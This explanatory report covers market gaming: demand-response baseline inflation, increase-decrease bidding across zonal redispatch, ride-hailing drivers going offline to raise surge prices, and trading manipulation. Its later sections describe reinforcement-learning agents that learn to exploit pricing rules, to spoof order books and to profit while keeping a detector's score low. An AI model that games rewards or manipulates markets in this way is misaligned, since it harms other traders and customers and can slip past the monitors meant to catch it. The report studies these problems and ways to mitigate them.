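The Maryland Stadium Authority, which owns the Camden Yards baseball park in Baltimore, took part through a contractor, Enerwise. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) with Enerwise, the authority's staff testified that the contractor had told them to switch on everything they could before an event. Before a test in August 2009, they turned on the stadium lights, air handlers and other equipment, then turned them off 15 minutes before the start. In September 2010, PJM announced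 an emergency two hours ahead. Although the Orioles had no game that day, witnesses saw the stadium lights come on, which added to demand just as the grid was heading into the emergency.

Nobody made money from the lights. In the 2009 test, Enerwise's customers as a group beat their target by more than the lights and other equipment had added, so they would have met it anyway. In 2010 PJM noticed the odd pattern and refused to use the same-day method, and the authority met its commitment under a different method. Enerwise paid a penalty of $780,000 and agreed to spend $500,000 on metering and automatic controls. It also repaid $20,726 for a separate fault, which was registering the authority for the output of two backup generators that could not reliably run together. Enerwise neither admitted nor denied a violation.

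### A week of waste for five weeks of pay

The most expensive of these baseline schemes came later and involved Linde, an industrial gas company whose plant in Indiana separates oxygen, nitrogen and argon from air and can draw 330 MW. The Midwestern grid operator, MISO, calculated the plant's baseline from its average use on certain days in the previous 45, again leaving out days with accepted offers. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2024) describes how Linde worked out that seven days of high use would set the baseline for the next 38 days. At that ratio, inflating the baseline is profitable if the payment per unit is more than about 18% of the price of the wasted electricity.

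At first Linde mostly timed its production to suit the baseline. From 2020 it also ran equipment solely to raise its electricity use, and released the separated gases back into the air. It agreed to return $48.5 million and pay a $10.5 million penalty, and the utility that had enrolled it returned another $7.7 million. Neither admitted nor denied a violation.

FERC's enforcement staff relied on a market rule that requires sellers to follow the operator's instructions, and did not accuse Linde of fraud. Linde had fixed its schedule before any instruction arrived. This kind of rule is easier to enforce because the regulator does not have to prove intent to deceive.

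Payments for energy efficiency raise the same problem, because they too depend on what would have happened otherwise. In April 2026, FERC ordered American Efficient and its affiliates to return about $410 million and pay a $722 million penalty after finding that their project did not reduce energy use. All these cases involve companies run by people. They show what the rules made possible, but not how common baseline inflation is, because they include only schemes that were discovered.

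### Baselines that are harder to inflate

An operator can set baselines from customers' own forecasts of their use instead of from their past use. It then calls on only some customers, chosen at random, to cut their use, and fines the others if they miss their forecasts. Vuelvas et al. and Muthirayan et al. have proposed baseline mechanisms with random selection. According to *Mitigating Increase-Decrease Gaming with Alternative Connection Agreements* (2025), they showed that a small enough degree of randomness can reduce gaming without much loss of efficiency.

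The earlier example shows why the chance of a call has to be small. Suppose the customer forecasts 120 kWh for an hour in which it needs 100. If the operator calls on the customer, the customer collects 40 for doing nothing. If not, the customer can avoid the fine by using the full 120 kWh, which wastes 2. The customer is better off forecasting honestly only if the chance of a call is less than 1 in 21. The operator would then need more than 21 enrolled customers for each one it calls, and it could never call on all of them in an emergency.

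An operator can measure reductions without a forecast by using a control group. Suppose 1,000 similar homes enrol and the operator asks a random half to cut back. If those homes average 1.7 kWh in the hour and the others average 2.0, the reduction is 0.3 kWh per home, or 150 kWh across the 500 homes. A household can't raise its pay by using more beforehand, because its own past use doesn't enter the calculation. But the method needs many similar customers, so it would not work for a paper mill. It also fails if one company controls the equipment in both groups, since that company could raise consumption in the control group.

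Operators can also require customers to prove that they can deliver their promised reductions. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts MISO's Revised Demand Resource Real Power Testing Requirements* (2025) describes stricter tests for customers in MISO's area. Customers that have not promised to keep their demand below a fixed ceiling must demonstrate their full registered reduction, and exemptions are harder to get. But a test shows only what a customer can do that day. For its 2009 test, Enerwise sent an engineer to bypass a sensor by hand so that both of the stadium authority's generators could run for an hour.

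No baseline is needed if customers pay the current wholesale price. In the example, a customer paying 2 per kWh during the event saves 2 for each kWh it doesn't use, whatever it used last week. But a customer that can't cut back pays 200 for that hour instead of 10.

### Selling power in order to buy it back

The second scheme exploits electricity markets that set prices without accounting for parts of the grid. Much of Europe sets a single price for each large zone the day before delivery, as if power could flow freely within the zone. When the resulting schedule would overload a line, the grid operator pays to change it by having plants on the surplus side of the line produce less and plants on the other side produce more. This is called redispatch.

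European grid operators have often required power plants to change their output to relieve congestion, and reimbursed their costs. Others have proposed that operators buy these changes in a second market instead. *Market-Based Redispatch in Zonal Electricity Markets*, by Hirth and Schlecht, analyses how power companies that expect this second market adjust their bids in the first to profit in the second, a strategy known as increase-decrease gaming.

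In a simple example, a zone has a northern and a southern half. All the demand, 1,000 MW, is in the south, and the line between the halves can carry 400 MW. The north has 300 MW of plants that cost 20 per MWh to run, 200 MW that cost 30 and 100 MW that cost 55. The south has plenty of plants that cost 50. If every plant offers its power at cost, the zonal price is 50 and the north sells 500 MW, which is 100 MW more than the line can carry.

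The operator now pays southern plants 50 per MWh to produce 100 MW more. Northern plants with a cost of 30 per MWh are willing to produce 100 MW less. They have already sold their power at 50, so they buy it back from the operator at 30, the amount they save by not running. The operator loses 20 on each MWh.

A northern plant with a cost of 55 would lose 5 per MWh by running and selling at 50. But an owner who expects redispatch can offer the plant's power at 30, sell it at 50 and buy it back at 30, earning 20 per MWh without running the plant. If all the plants with a cost of 55 do this, the schedule changes as follows.

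| | Every plant offers at cost | Costliest northern plants game |
|---|---|---|
| Northern sales the day before | 500 MW | 600 MW |
| Scheduled overload on the line | 100 MW | 200 MW |
| Northern output after redispatch | 400 MW | 400 MW |
| Operator's cost per hour | 2,000 | 4,000 |

The same plants run in both cases, so no fuel is wasted. But the scheduled overload doubles, and the operator pays twice as much to remove it. Customers eventually cover that cost through their bills.

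A plant in the south can profit by withholding its power from the day-ahead market. If southern power were scarcer and the operator had to pay 70 for it, a plant with a cost of 45 would earn 5 by selling the day before and 25 by waiting for redispatch. When the plant waits, northern plants are scheduled to meet more of the demand, which adds to the overload. Ride-hailing drivers who go offline until fares rise also withhold supply, but they do it to raise the price itself.

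### Why small plants can do it too

Hirth and Schlecht showed that this gaming can occur under perfect competition, where every company is a price taker. In the example, the plant with a cost of 55 could be tiny, because it profits from the difference between the zonal price of 50 and the buy-back price of 30 without affecting either price. Demand reduction in a spectrum auction shrinks when each bidder is small, but breaking up large power companies would not stop this scheme, because the small plants would still double the overload together, even though each adds only a little.

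Hirth and Schlecht also warn of windfall profits and bad investment incentives. An old northern plant that can no longer compete may earn enough from gaming to stay open, and investors have a reason to build in the north, where there is already too much power. Hirth and Schlecht attribute the problem to pairing a market that ignores location with one that depends on it, and they advise against combining the two.

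Their argument is a theorem about profit-maximising companies, but such markets have existed. The Hertie School's *Study*, a summary of their work, gives California as an example. After liberalisation in the late 1990s, the state introduced a two-zone market and managed congestion within each zone through market-based redispatch. According to the summary, this kind of gaming usually led to a new market design or intervention by the regulator.

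The profit is less certain when companies can't predict congestion. If the line is not overloaded, the plant with a cost of 55 has to deliver power it sold at 50, and loses 5 per MWh. Gaming is still profitable on average if the chance of redispatch is above 20%.

Gaming can also eliminate the price gap it exploits if enough plants do it. If the north had 600 MW of plants with a cost of 55 instead of 100 MW, northern offers at 30 or less would cover the entire demand, and the zonal price would fall to 30, leaving no gap. Zobernig argues in a 2026 conference paper that uncertainty and strategic interaction considerably weaken the incentive to game over the long term. The paper concludes, against Hirth and Schlecht's advice, that market-based redispatch with suitable limits can be an efficient alternative. The strength of the incentive depends largely on how regular the congestion is, since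 a company would have little trouble predicting it where the same line overloads on most windy days.

### Bidding programs between two markets

A program could learn this strategy without any model of the grid. Suppose a Q-learning program bids for the plant with a cost of 55, can offer its power at either 55 or 30, and faces redispatch on 60% of days. Offering at 55 earns nothing, while offering at 30 earns an average of 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 5 = 10 per MWh. The program would learn to offer at 30, much as the earlier Q-learning buyer learned to order less.

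To study this kind of learning, Zobernig (2023) simulated a zonal day-ahead market followed by redispatch, with bidders that use reinforcement learning with a neural network. The stated aim was for these agents to raise their rewards by finding opportunities between the two markets, and increase-decrease gaming was the expected example. Such a model can test whether agents can learn this strategy, but it is weaker evidence of how often they would learn it in a real market, where congestion is less regular and there are other profitable strategies to find.

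*Mitigating Increase-Decrease Gaming* mentions simulations with several learning agents in local flexibility markets, where the operator of a regional network buys changes in supply and demand. *Game Theory and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Zonal Ancillary Markets* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning has become more common in electricity market research but remains difficult to apply to real markets, partly because there are few theoretical results. In one earlier simulation it describes, the learning producers had market power and chose from a fixed list of bids. Higher profits there would not by themselves be evidence of increase-decrease gaming, because a large producer can also gain by withholding supply. The argument that programs will learn this gaming is therefore based more on the size and regularity of the reward than on experiments. None of this work concerns language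 models.

### Closing the gap between the two prices

Nodal pricing removes the opportunity by setting a separate price at each point of the grid. In the example, the northern price would be 30 and the southern price 50, so a plant with a cost of 55 would gain nothing by selling. But northern plants would earn 20 less per MWh than they do now, and would probably oppose the change. Nodal pricing also doesn't stop a plant from raising the price where it faces little competition.

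Cost-based redispatch keeps the single zonal price and removes the profit from the second step. When the operator tells a plant to stay off, the plant pays back the costs it saves by not running. A plant with a cost of 55 per MWh that sold at 50 would then lose 5. This works only if the operator knows the plant's true cost. If the plant could convince the operator that its cost was 35, it would pay back 35 and keep 15.

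Fuel costs are fairly easy to check, but a factory's cost of stopping production is not, which makes it hard to include large consumers in redispatch. *Analysis of a capacity-based redispatch mechanism*, by Ehrhart, Eicke and colleagues, examines a design meant to include them without inviting gaming. The design pays participants for being available, whether or not the operator uses them, but the paper finds that it falls short of its aim.

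Limits on prices in the second market make gaming less attractive. If northern plants had to pay at least 45 to buy back their power, the plant with a cost of 55 would gain 5 instead of 20, and the chance of redispatch would have to exceed 50% for gaming to be profitable. But plants with a cost of 30 would no longer volunteer, since running would be cheaper for them than buying back. *Mitigating Increase-Decrease Gaming* notes that caps and fixed prices narrow the gap but don't remove the incentive. It studies a different defence, in which the network operator first uses special connection agreements to prevent gaming and then buys whatever flexibility it still needs.

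Holmberg (2024), in *The inc-dec game and how to mitigate it*, also considers local network tariffs. A charge of 20 per MWh on northern sales would remove the profit in the example. But it would also discourage useful northern production whenever the line had room, so the charge would have to vary with congestion.

Operators can also monitor the market and punish those who game it. ISO-NE's monitoring unit referred the paper mills to FERC within weeks after the scheme ended, but the cases took five and eight years to settle, and by then both mills had been through bankruptcy. Increase-decrease gaming would be harder to prove, because a plant that offers power below its cost may look like a plant with a lower cost, whereas the mills' meter readings jumped sharply at 7 a.m.

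Bidding programs would also make intent harder to establish. FERC's rule against manipulation requires evidence that a company acted knowingly, and in the mills' cases that evidence included conversations about how to freeze the baseline. A company whose software has learned to game the market may have had no such conversation. The rule that FERC used against Linde would be easier to apply to such a company, because it concerns whether a participant did what the operator paid for.

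## Ride-hailing: drivers who go offline to raise the surge price

Ride-hailing platforms such as Uber and Lyft raise fares when more people in an area want rides than there are free drivers. This surge price is meant to discourage some riders and attract more drivers. But the platform counts free drivers through an app that drivers can switch off at any time. They can therefore fake a shortage, much as the paper mills in Maine faked a high baseline, then switch the app back on to collect the higher fare.

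Uber doesn't publish its surge formula. Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, used a simple stand-in:

surge fee = maximum surge fee × (requests − free drivers)/requests.

The rider pays the surge fee on top of the base fare, and the fee is zero if there are enough drivers. For example, with 10 requests, 6 free drivers and a maximum surge fee of 30, the surge fee is 12. If two of those drivers switch off their apps, it rises to 18, although the same cars are still parked nearby.

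### What happened at Reagan National

The most direct evidence comes from Reagan National Airport, just outside Washington. WJLA's *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges*, a local television report from May 2019, describes a parking lot where 120 to 150 drivers waited for the evening rush. Several times a night, they all switched off their apps for a minute or two, then switched them back on when the fare had risen. *Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport* (Youn, 2019) quotes a driver who said they did this five minutes before planes landed and that fares rose by $10, $12 or sometimes $19.

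The drivers said they did it because the companies took too much of each fare. Lyft replied that the practice broke its rules and that drivers could lose their accounts for it. Uber called it "neither widespread or permissible" and said the company had technical safeguards against it. Drive United, a drivers' group, did not deny the practice and blamed low pay.

Drivers elsewhere had tried something similar. In *Hands on the Wheel*, Möhlmann and Zalmanson (2017) used interviews and forum posts to study how Uber drivers try to regain control over their work, and found that some do it by gaming the system. A University of Warwick summary of this line of research mentions interviews in New York and London and 1,012 posts on a drivers' forum. One driver on the forum urged others to "stay logged off until surge" and claimed that this happened every week. The forum posts are weaker evidence than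 the airport drivers' accounts because they don't show how many people followed the advice or whether fares rose.

Schröder and colleagues looked for signs of the practice in about 28 million Uber price estimates they recorded on 137 routes in 59 urban areas between 31 May and 25 June 2019. At Reagan National Airport, slow traffic explained the surge fee during commuting hours, since it kept drivers busy for longer. But between about 7 p.m. and 3 a.m., the fee repeatedly jumped by around $10 for about 20 minutes at a time.

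These evening surges didn't follow demand closely. On the evening that Schröder and colleagues examined in most detail, the correlation between the surge fee and the number of seats on arriving planes was at most 0.31. The surges came every 30 to 40 minutes, while planes landed about every two minutes. The fare for Uber's premium service hardly surged.

The weak correlation makes demand an unlikely cause, but it gives little support to the driver's claim that the group timed its exits to landings. Planes land so often that a driver who goes offline at almost any moment does so five minutes before a landing.

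The researchers found similar price patterns in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, New York and Chennai. They couldn't see how many drivers were online in any of these cities, and they acknowledge that the similarity doesn't prove manipulation. When they compared individual surges by height, length and frequency, they couldn't clearly distinguish suspicious places from ordinary ones. Only the platforms have the records that could show whether drivers manipulated prices.

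### Why a driver who waits would rather not

In this invented example, twelve drivers are waiting for ten riders, the base fare is 15, and the surge fee follows the formula above with a maximum of 30. If all the drivers stay online, there is no surge. Ten of them get a rider, so the twelve drivers earn an average of 12.5 each.

Now suppose six drivers go offline before the riders open the app. The platform counts ten requests and six drivers, so it applies a multiplier of 1.8, which raises the fare to 27. The six online drivers each take a rider at that fare. The other six switch their apps back on before the price falls and share the remaining four riders, earning 18 each on average. If all ten riders accept the higher fare, the drivers collect 270 instead of 150.

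Everyone in the group is better off, but each driver who waits would rather be one of those who stayed online. If one of the waiting drivers goes back online, the platform counts seven drivers and sets the fare at 24. That driver is certain to get a rider and earns 24 instead of an average of 18. The same reasoning applies to the next driver, as the table shows.

| Drivers online | Fare | Each online driver earns | Each waiting driver earns on average |
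|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 27 | 27 | 18 |
| 7 | 24 | 24 | 14.4 |
| 8 | 21 | 21 | 10.5 |
| 9 | 18 | 18 | 6 |
| 10 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 12 | 15 | 12.5 | none waiting |

At every step, a waiting driver gains by going back online, until all twelve are online and the surge is gone. A driver who then goes offline alone gains nothing, because eleven drivers are still enough for ten riders.

Riders can also spoil the scheme by refusing to pay the higher fare. If two of the ten give up at a fare of 27, the waiting drivers share only two riders and earn 9 each on average, less than if nobody had gone offline. Drivers could still earn more than that by taking turns, since one who waited half the time would average 18. But two people would miss rides they would have taken at the base fare, while four drivers were idle.

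### What holds the group together

A driver's incentive to stay online while others go offline depends on how many riders there are. Schröder and colleagues studied a game with two drivers who each decide whether to go offline briefly. If only one does, the other gets the first customer at the higher fare, and the driver who went offline gets a customer only if there is a second. The table uses their model to calculate one driver's average earnings with a base fare of 15 and a maximum surge fee of 10, assuming that riders pay whatever the platform asks.

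| Average number of customers | Both stay online | Only this driver leaves | Only the other leaves | Both leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 9.0 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 15.0 |
| 1.5 | 11.3 | 9.2 | 18.3 | 18.8 |
| 1.8 | 13.5 | 15.6 | 19.4 | 22.5 |

With 1.2 customers, each driver does better by staying online whatever the other does, even though both would earn more if both went offline. With 1.5, a driver gains by going offline only if the other does too, so the outcome depends on trust. With 1.8, a driver who goes offline will probably still get a customer, so both go offline without any agreement.

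At an airport on a busy evening, drivers may therefore need little discipline to go offline together. When there are fewer riders, a shared parking lot probably helps, because drivers can talk and they meet several times a night. By contrast, a driver who reads a forum post calling for everyone to log off can't tell who else has complied. Going offline for a minute or two also limits what a driver loses if the others don't follow.

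Schröder and colleagues simulated 160 drivers facing steady demand to test whether these incentives could produce the surges at Reagan National. The simulated fares also jumped repeatedly outside commuting hours. However, the researchers had the drivers maximise the group's earnings and let them stay offline for at most 20 minutes, so the simulation can't show that drivers would keep cooperating or explain why the real surges lasted about 20 minutes.

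### Capping the surge or correcting the count

Uber responded to the reports from Reagan National by capping the surge fee there. The cap explains why the evening surges in the recordings all peaked at about the same level, but the surges evidently continued. Schröder and colleagues argue that a cap can backfire if riders are sensitive to price.

In the example of the twelve drivers, a fare cap lowers what riders pay during a surge but also makes the scheme less risky for drivers. When two riders refused to pay 27, a driver who waited earned only 9. If a cap limits the fare to 21 and all ten riders accept it, the six drivers who wait share four riders and earn 14 each, more than the 12.5 they would earn if everyone stayed online.

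Schröder and colleagues suggest offering shared rides, which need fewer drivers, or better public transport, which gives riders an alternative when the fare rises. Both make it riskier for a driver to go offline, though building a new train line to an airport may take years.

A platform could also keep counting drivers for a few minutes after they switch off their apps. In the example, it would still count twelve drivers and leave the fare at 15. But when drivers actually went home, the fare would rise too late and riders would have to wait for a car. Removing drivers from the platform, as Lyft threatened to do, requires distinguishing those who are manipulating the count from those who are taking a break.

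### Refusing short trips is a different problem

Drivers also respond to surge pricing by turning down trips that don't pay enough. They do this because of how the platform pays for trips of different lengths. These drivers are choosing the best-paid trips at the current surge price, whereas drivers who go offline are trying to raise that price by reducing the number of available drivers.

Garg and Nazerzadeh (2019) studied this problem in *Driver Surge Pricing* while Uber was changing how it paid drivers. Nazerzadeh worked at Uber, and their theory informed the new design. Platforms had usually multiplied the whole fare during a surge, so a multiplier of 1.6 added 60% to any trip. Uber's new method adds roughly the same sum to every trip, with an adjustment for very long ones.

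A multiplier favours long trips because the driver keeps the higher rate until the trip ends, even if the surge ends sooner. Suppose a driver normally earns 30 an hour, a surge doubles that rate, and the surge will end within ten minutes. The driver can accept a 10-minute trip now or wait five minutes in the hope of a 40-minute one. Accepting the short trip earns the driver 10, plus 17.5 at the normal rate over the next 35 minutes, for a total of 27.5. If the driver waits and gets the long trip, they earn 40 over the same 45 minutes. If they don't get it, they earn 20 at the normal rate after the wait. Refusing the short trip earns more on average if the chance of getting the long one is above 37.5%.

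Suppose the platform adds 12.5 to each trip instead, which costs it the same overall if short and long trips are equally common. The short trip then pays 17.5, and a driver who takes it earns a total of 35 over 45 minutes. The long trip pays 32.5, so the driver has no reason to hold out for it.

Garg and Nazerzadeh proved that under a multiplier, a driver who maximises long-run earnings may refuse short trips during a surge and long trips outside one, since a long ordinary trip could make the driver miss the next surge. They also found payments that can make it best to accept every trip. During a surge, these take the form

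pay = m × trip length + z × (chance that the surge is over when the trip ends),

where the platform chooses the constants m and z. If surges last 15 minutes on average and the gaps between them last an hour, this chance is 51% for a 12-minute trip and 76% for a 36-minute trip, and it never exceeds 80%. The second part of the payment therefore changes little with length once a trip is fairly long, which is why a fixed sum works almost as well.

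A fixed sum still pays too much for very short trips and too little for long ones, so drivers may refuse long trips if surges are very lucrative. A multiplier works better when surges last for hours. If a surge pays far more than ordinary work, no payment rule can make drivers accept every ordinary trip, because they would rather wait for the surge.

To test the idea, Garg and Nazerzadeh used records of 503,383 trips by 3,811 drivers for RideAustin, a nonprofit ride-hailing company in Texas. They matched each driver who took a trip with another who was free nearby, and compared the pair's earnings over the next 90 minutes. Under RideAustin's multiplier, only long trips became more valuable as the surge rose, and drivers would often have earned more by refusing short ones. They then recalculated the payments using fixed sums instead of the multiplier, keeping the total cost at each surge level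 the same. With fixed sums, trips of every length became more valuable as the surge rose, and short trips during high surges were worth about $15 an hour more than under the multiplier.

This was a recalculation, so it assumes that drivers would have behaved the same way under the new payments. A fixed sum also does not stop drivers from going offline to lower the count of free drivers. The drivers at Reagan National described their surges as dollar amounts, and a driver gets a fixed sum even if the next trip is short.

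Drivers can refuse trips selectively only if they know what a trip will pay. Platforms have often hidden the destination until pickup, but some drivers called the rider to ask and then cancelled. Uber told WUSA9, a Washington broadcaster, that drivers can now see their pay and destination before they accept, so short trips have to pay enough to be worth taking.

### Prices that look ahead

Going offline and waiting is sometimes useful. Ma, Fang and Parkes (2018), in *Spatio-Temporal Pricing for Ridesharing Platforms*, give the example of a stadium ten minutes before the end of a game. A platform that considers only current demand sends a driver away on a cheap trip that yields at most 5 after costs. When the game ends, no driver is there to pick up riders who would pay far more. A driver who refuses that trip and waits gains 25, and the total value to riders and drivers also rises.

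Waiting helps in this case because the shortage is real. The platform's count of free drivers would fall in the same way if drivers faked a shortage by going offline.

Ma and colleagues propose a mechanism that removes the reason to wait by planning ahead. The platform plans which driver will take which rider over a period such as the next half hour, to maximise the riders' total value minus the drivers' costs. It then sets a price for each combination of origin, destination and starting time. A trip away from the stadium just before the game ends would have to pay enough to make up for missing the rush, and so would a trip to a suburb with few riders. If several sets of prices would support the plan, the platform uses the one that pays drivers least. When a driver declines a trip, the platform makes a new plan from that point and charges no penalty.

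Ma and colleagues proved that accepting every assigned trip is then an equilibrium, even after some drivers depart from the plan. Their simulations suggest that riders and drivers together would be significantly better off than under prices set without regard to the future.

For the mechanism to work, however, the platform must know every trip that riders will want during the period, what they would pay, and when and where each driver will become available. Drivers must know this too, or at least trust that the platform does. The model also assumes that drivers don't mind where they end up, but real drivers may refuse a trip because they want to go home.

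The equilibrium also protects only against a driver who acts alone. Ma and colleagues showed that riders and drivers can't do better by leaving to run their own service, but that result doesn't cover drivers who go offline together and then return. They also proved that no mechanism with the same economic properties can make accepting trips each driver's best choice regardless of what other drivers do.

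### If one program dispatched the cars

A company that owned all the cars would not have to worry about drivers breaking an agreement to stay offline. In the invented example, a program that controlled all twelve cars could hold six back, collect 270 instead of 150, and keep the whole gain. A company that set its own fares could charge more without holding cars back, so it would need to do this only if it sold rides through a platform that set fares by counting free cars.

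Schröder and colleagues mention autonomous fleets only briefly, as one of several developments that could lead to unintended collective behaviour. But their simulation of human drivers gives some idea of what a single dispatcher might do. They limited each driver's time offline so that drivers would earn similar amounts, and they note that the group would have earned the most if some drivers had always stayed offline. A program designed only to maximize the fleet's total income would not need to spread the offline time across cars, so it might keep some off the road permanently.

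This inference comes from a model in which drivers follow a fixed strategy, so it doesn't show that a program would learn to withhold cars by itself. The evidence from the airport and the forums concerns people, and none of these studies tested learning programs or language models.

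## Trading agents that learn to move asset prices

A trader in a financial market moves the price just by trading, whereas the drivers at Reagan National had to switch off their apps to move the fare. A large purchase uses up the cheapest offers, and other traders may take it as a sign that the buyer knows something, so the price rises. This effect, known as price impact, usually costs the trader money, because a trader who buys a lot pays more for each unit. But the trader can profit from it if they can push the price up a long way and then sell without pushing it all the way back down.

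### A round trip that makes money

Suppose a share trades at 100. A program buys one share in each of four steps, then sells two shares in each of two steps, so it ends with none. Each trade has an execution cost of half the square of its size, because larger trades get worse prices. That comes to 0.5 for each purchase and 2 for each sale, or 6 in total.

If a trade of v shares moves the price by v and the program buys four shares one at a time, it pays 100, 101, 102 and 103, for a total of 406. The price is now 104. The program then sells two shares at 104 and two at 102, for a total of 412. The difference of 6 equals the execution costs, so the profit is zero. With these costs, every round trip earns zero when impact is proportional to trade size, whatever the order of the trades.

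Now suppose that a trade of v shares moves the price by the square root of v. Each one-share purchase costs the same as before, because the square root of 1 is 1. But the first sale of two shares lowers the price by only 1.41, so the program sells two shares at 104 and two at 102.59, for a total of 413.17 and a profit of about 1.17. The four one-share purchases raised the price by 4 in total, while the two sales of two shares each lowered it by only 2.83.

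A dynamic arbitrage, as the term is used here, is a series of trades that starts and ends with no holdings and makes a profit on average purely through the trader's own effect on the price. In 2004, the economists Gur Huberman and Werner Stanzl showed that if this effect is permanent and doesn't change over time, only an effect proportional to trade size rules out this kind of profit.

Measured price impact usually grows less than proportionally with trade size, so a single large trade tends to move the price less than several small ones that add up to the same size. This doesn't guarantee a profit in real markets, because part of the impact may fade before the trader sells, and execution costs limit the scale of the trading. If the program in the example doubled all its trades, it would lose 3.72 instead of gaining 1.17.

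### Finding the strategy from limited data

A trader who wants to exploit this has to learn how the price responds. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) compared two ways of learning this in a simulated market for one asset. Each round had 21 steps, and the trader had to end it with no holdings. Price impact grew with trade size to the power of 0.1, so a trade of 15 units moved the price only 1.3 times as much as a trade of one.

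The model-based trader started with the correct form of the market's equations but had to estimate three constants from 500 or 5,000 simulated orders. It then calculated the best strategy for those estimates. The other trader was a reinforcement-learning program that had no information about the equations. Its only inputs were its holdings, the time and the price, and it trained for 500 rounds. One neural network chose how much to trade, and another estimated how good each choice was.

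The researchers tested the strategies on 1,000 new rounds at each of three levels of volatility (the size of the random price movements). The table gives average profits in ten-thousandths of the unit of account.

| Trader | Low volatility | Medium volatility | High volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the equations and constants | 23 | 25 | 48 |
| Estimates constants from 5,000 orders | 13 | 1 | −4,082 |
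| Estimates constants from 500 orders | −1,071 | −2,562 | −5,942 |
| Reinforcement learning, 500 rounds | 5 | 5 | 11 |

At medium volatility, the learning program made a small but statistically significant profit, while the model-based trader lost money with 500 orders and roughly broke even with 5,000. At low volatility, the model-based trader beat the learning program, but only with ten times as much data. With 500 orders, its estimates of the constants were so poor that its strategies lost heavily.

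At high volatility, both methods' average results were too small to distinguish from luck. The learning program averaged 11, and a trader that knew everything about the market averaged 48. This result probably matters most for real trading, because Tsaknaki and colleagues took the high volatility from Microsoft's share price in April 2018. The medium level is less than a fifth of that.

The reward also makes it hard to tell how much the program discovered. At each step, the reward described in the paper adds the price times the quantity bought, so it favours buying even though buying costs money. The program learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything in the last one. When the researchers reversed the sign, the program sold first. By their formula, buying the same amount in each of the 20 steps, up to about 0.13 units per step, and then selling everything is profitable on average. A program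 rewarded for buying could therefore find a profitable manipulation without learning much about price impact.

### Orders that a trader doesn't want filled

A trader can also move a price without buying or selling anything. Most exchanges publish an order book, which lists how many shares traders are offering to buy or sell at each price. Spoofing means placing orders to mislead other traders and cancelling them before anyone can accept them.

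Suppose some traders estimate a share's value from the order book as

100 + 2 × (shares in buy orders − shares in sell orders)/(shares in all orders).

With 500 shares on each side, they would pay 100. A spoofer who owns 200 shares now adds an order to buy 1,000 more, slightly below the current price. The estimate rises to 101, and the spoofer sells its 200 shares at that price, cancels the order, and gains 200. But someone may accept the false order before the spoofer cancels it. The spoofer would then own 1,000 unwanted shares and would lose 1,000 if the price fell by 1.

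People spoof in real markets. Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, cites evidence of widespread spoofing on the Korea Exchange and notes that the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) filed and resolved 16 spoofing cases in 2020, one of them with a record $920 million settlement.

*Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Xintong Wang and Michael Wellman, 2017) simulates a market with spoofing in which some traders ignore the order book and others use it to estimate which prices other traders will accept. Reading the book was useful when there was no spoofer, but when there was one, the traders who read it bid prices up, as the spoofer wanted.

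Wang and Wellman then let the traders choose again between the two strategies. Fewer of them read the order book, and the traders' total gains generally fell. But in most of the simulated markets, some traders still read the book, as spoofing requires, because the information was useful even with false orders mixed in.

### A program that learns to spoof

The spoofer in that study followed a fixed strategy. Byrd asked whether a program that only tried to make money would discover spoofing. His simulated market had 1,000 traders who ignored the order book and 10 fast traders who used it to predict prices. He added a Q-learning program that could buy, sell, place orders slightly below the market price, and cancel them. Its reward was its trading profit minus a small charge for each request to the exchange.

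Byrd first trained a recogniser, a neural network that scores each sequence of 20 consecutive actions from 0 to 1 for how much it resembles spoofing. He trained it on the records of a spoofer he had written. On about 522,000 test sequences, it raised 36 false alarms and missed one case of spoofing.

The learning program learned to spoof without being instructed to. In one set of runs it earned $61,764 a day, and its average score from the recogniser was 0.755. A version that could not place orders below the market price or cancel them earned only $405.

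Byrd then used the recogniser during training in two ways. The first multiplied the reward from a profitable sale by one minus the score, so a sale that followed obvious spoofing received almost no reward. The second made the program less likely to choose an action that would raise the score.

| Learning program | Daily profit | Daily loss of a typical order-book trader | Recogniser's score |
|---|---|---|---|
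| Unable to cancel orders | $405 | $1,776 | 0.000 |
| Unconstrained | $61,764 | $756,587 | 0.755 |
| Score reduces the reward | $19,987 | $86,130 | 0.072 |
| Score changes the choice of action | $21,871 | $83,964 | 0.043 |

Byrd concludes that the constrained programs stayed profitable without learning to spoof. They earned about two thirds less than the unconstrained program, and the traders who followed the order book lost almost 90% less.

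However, these traders still lost nearly 50 times as much as they did to the program that couldn't cancel orders. The constrained programs may have found legitimate ways to profit from these traders, or ways of moving the price that were missing from the recogniser's examples. A low score is possible in either case, because all the examples of spoofing came from Byrd's own spoofer. He acknowledges that the method can only inhibit behaviour that the recogniser detects.

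The harm was also much larger than the program's profit. Based on Byrd's averages multiplied by the number of traders in each group, the order-book traders lost about $7 million a day to the unconstrained program's activity, and the program kept less than 1% of this. Almost all the rest went to the 1,000 other traders, who happened to benefit from the false prices. A fine based on the program's profit would therefore greatly understate the damage.

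### Programs that hold back together

Trading programs can also distort a price by trading less than they would if they competed fully. Unlike spoofing, this involves no false orders that an exchange could look for. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies this behavior in a simulated market where a few speculators know what an asset is really worth.

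A simplified example shows why speculators can earn more by both holding back. Suppose an asset is normally worth 100, two speculators know that today it is worth 124, and each unit ordered raises the price by 1. In the Nash equilibrium, each orders 8 units, the price is 116, and each earns 8 × 8 = 64. If each orders only 6, the price is 112 and each earns 6 × 12 = 72. But if one orders 6, the other can order 9, which brings the price to 115. The speculator who orders 9 then earns 81, while the other's profit falls to 54.

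The speculators can remove this temptation with a price-trigger strategy. Each orders 6 as long as the price stays near 112 when the value is 124. If the price goes well above that, both return to ordering 8 for a while. A speculator who orders more than 6 can gain 9 once but loses 8 in each round of punishment, so the threat of two rounds is enough to deter it.

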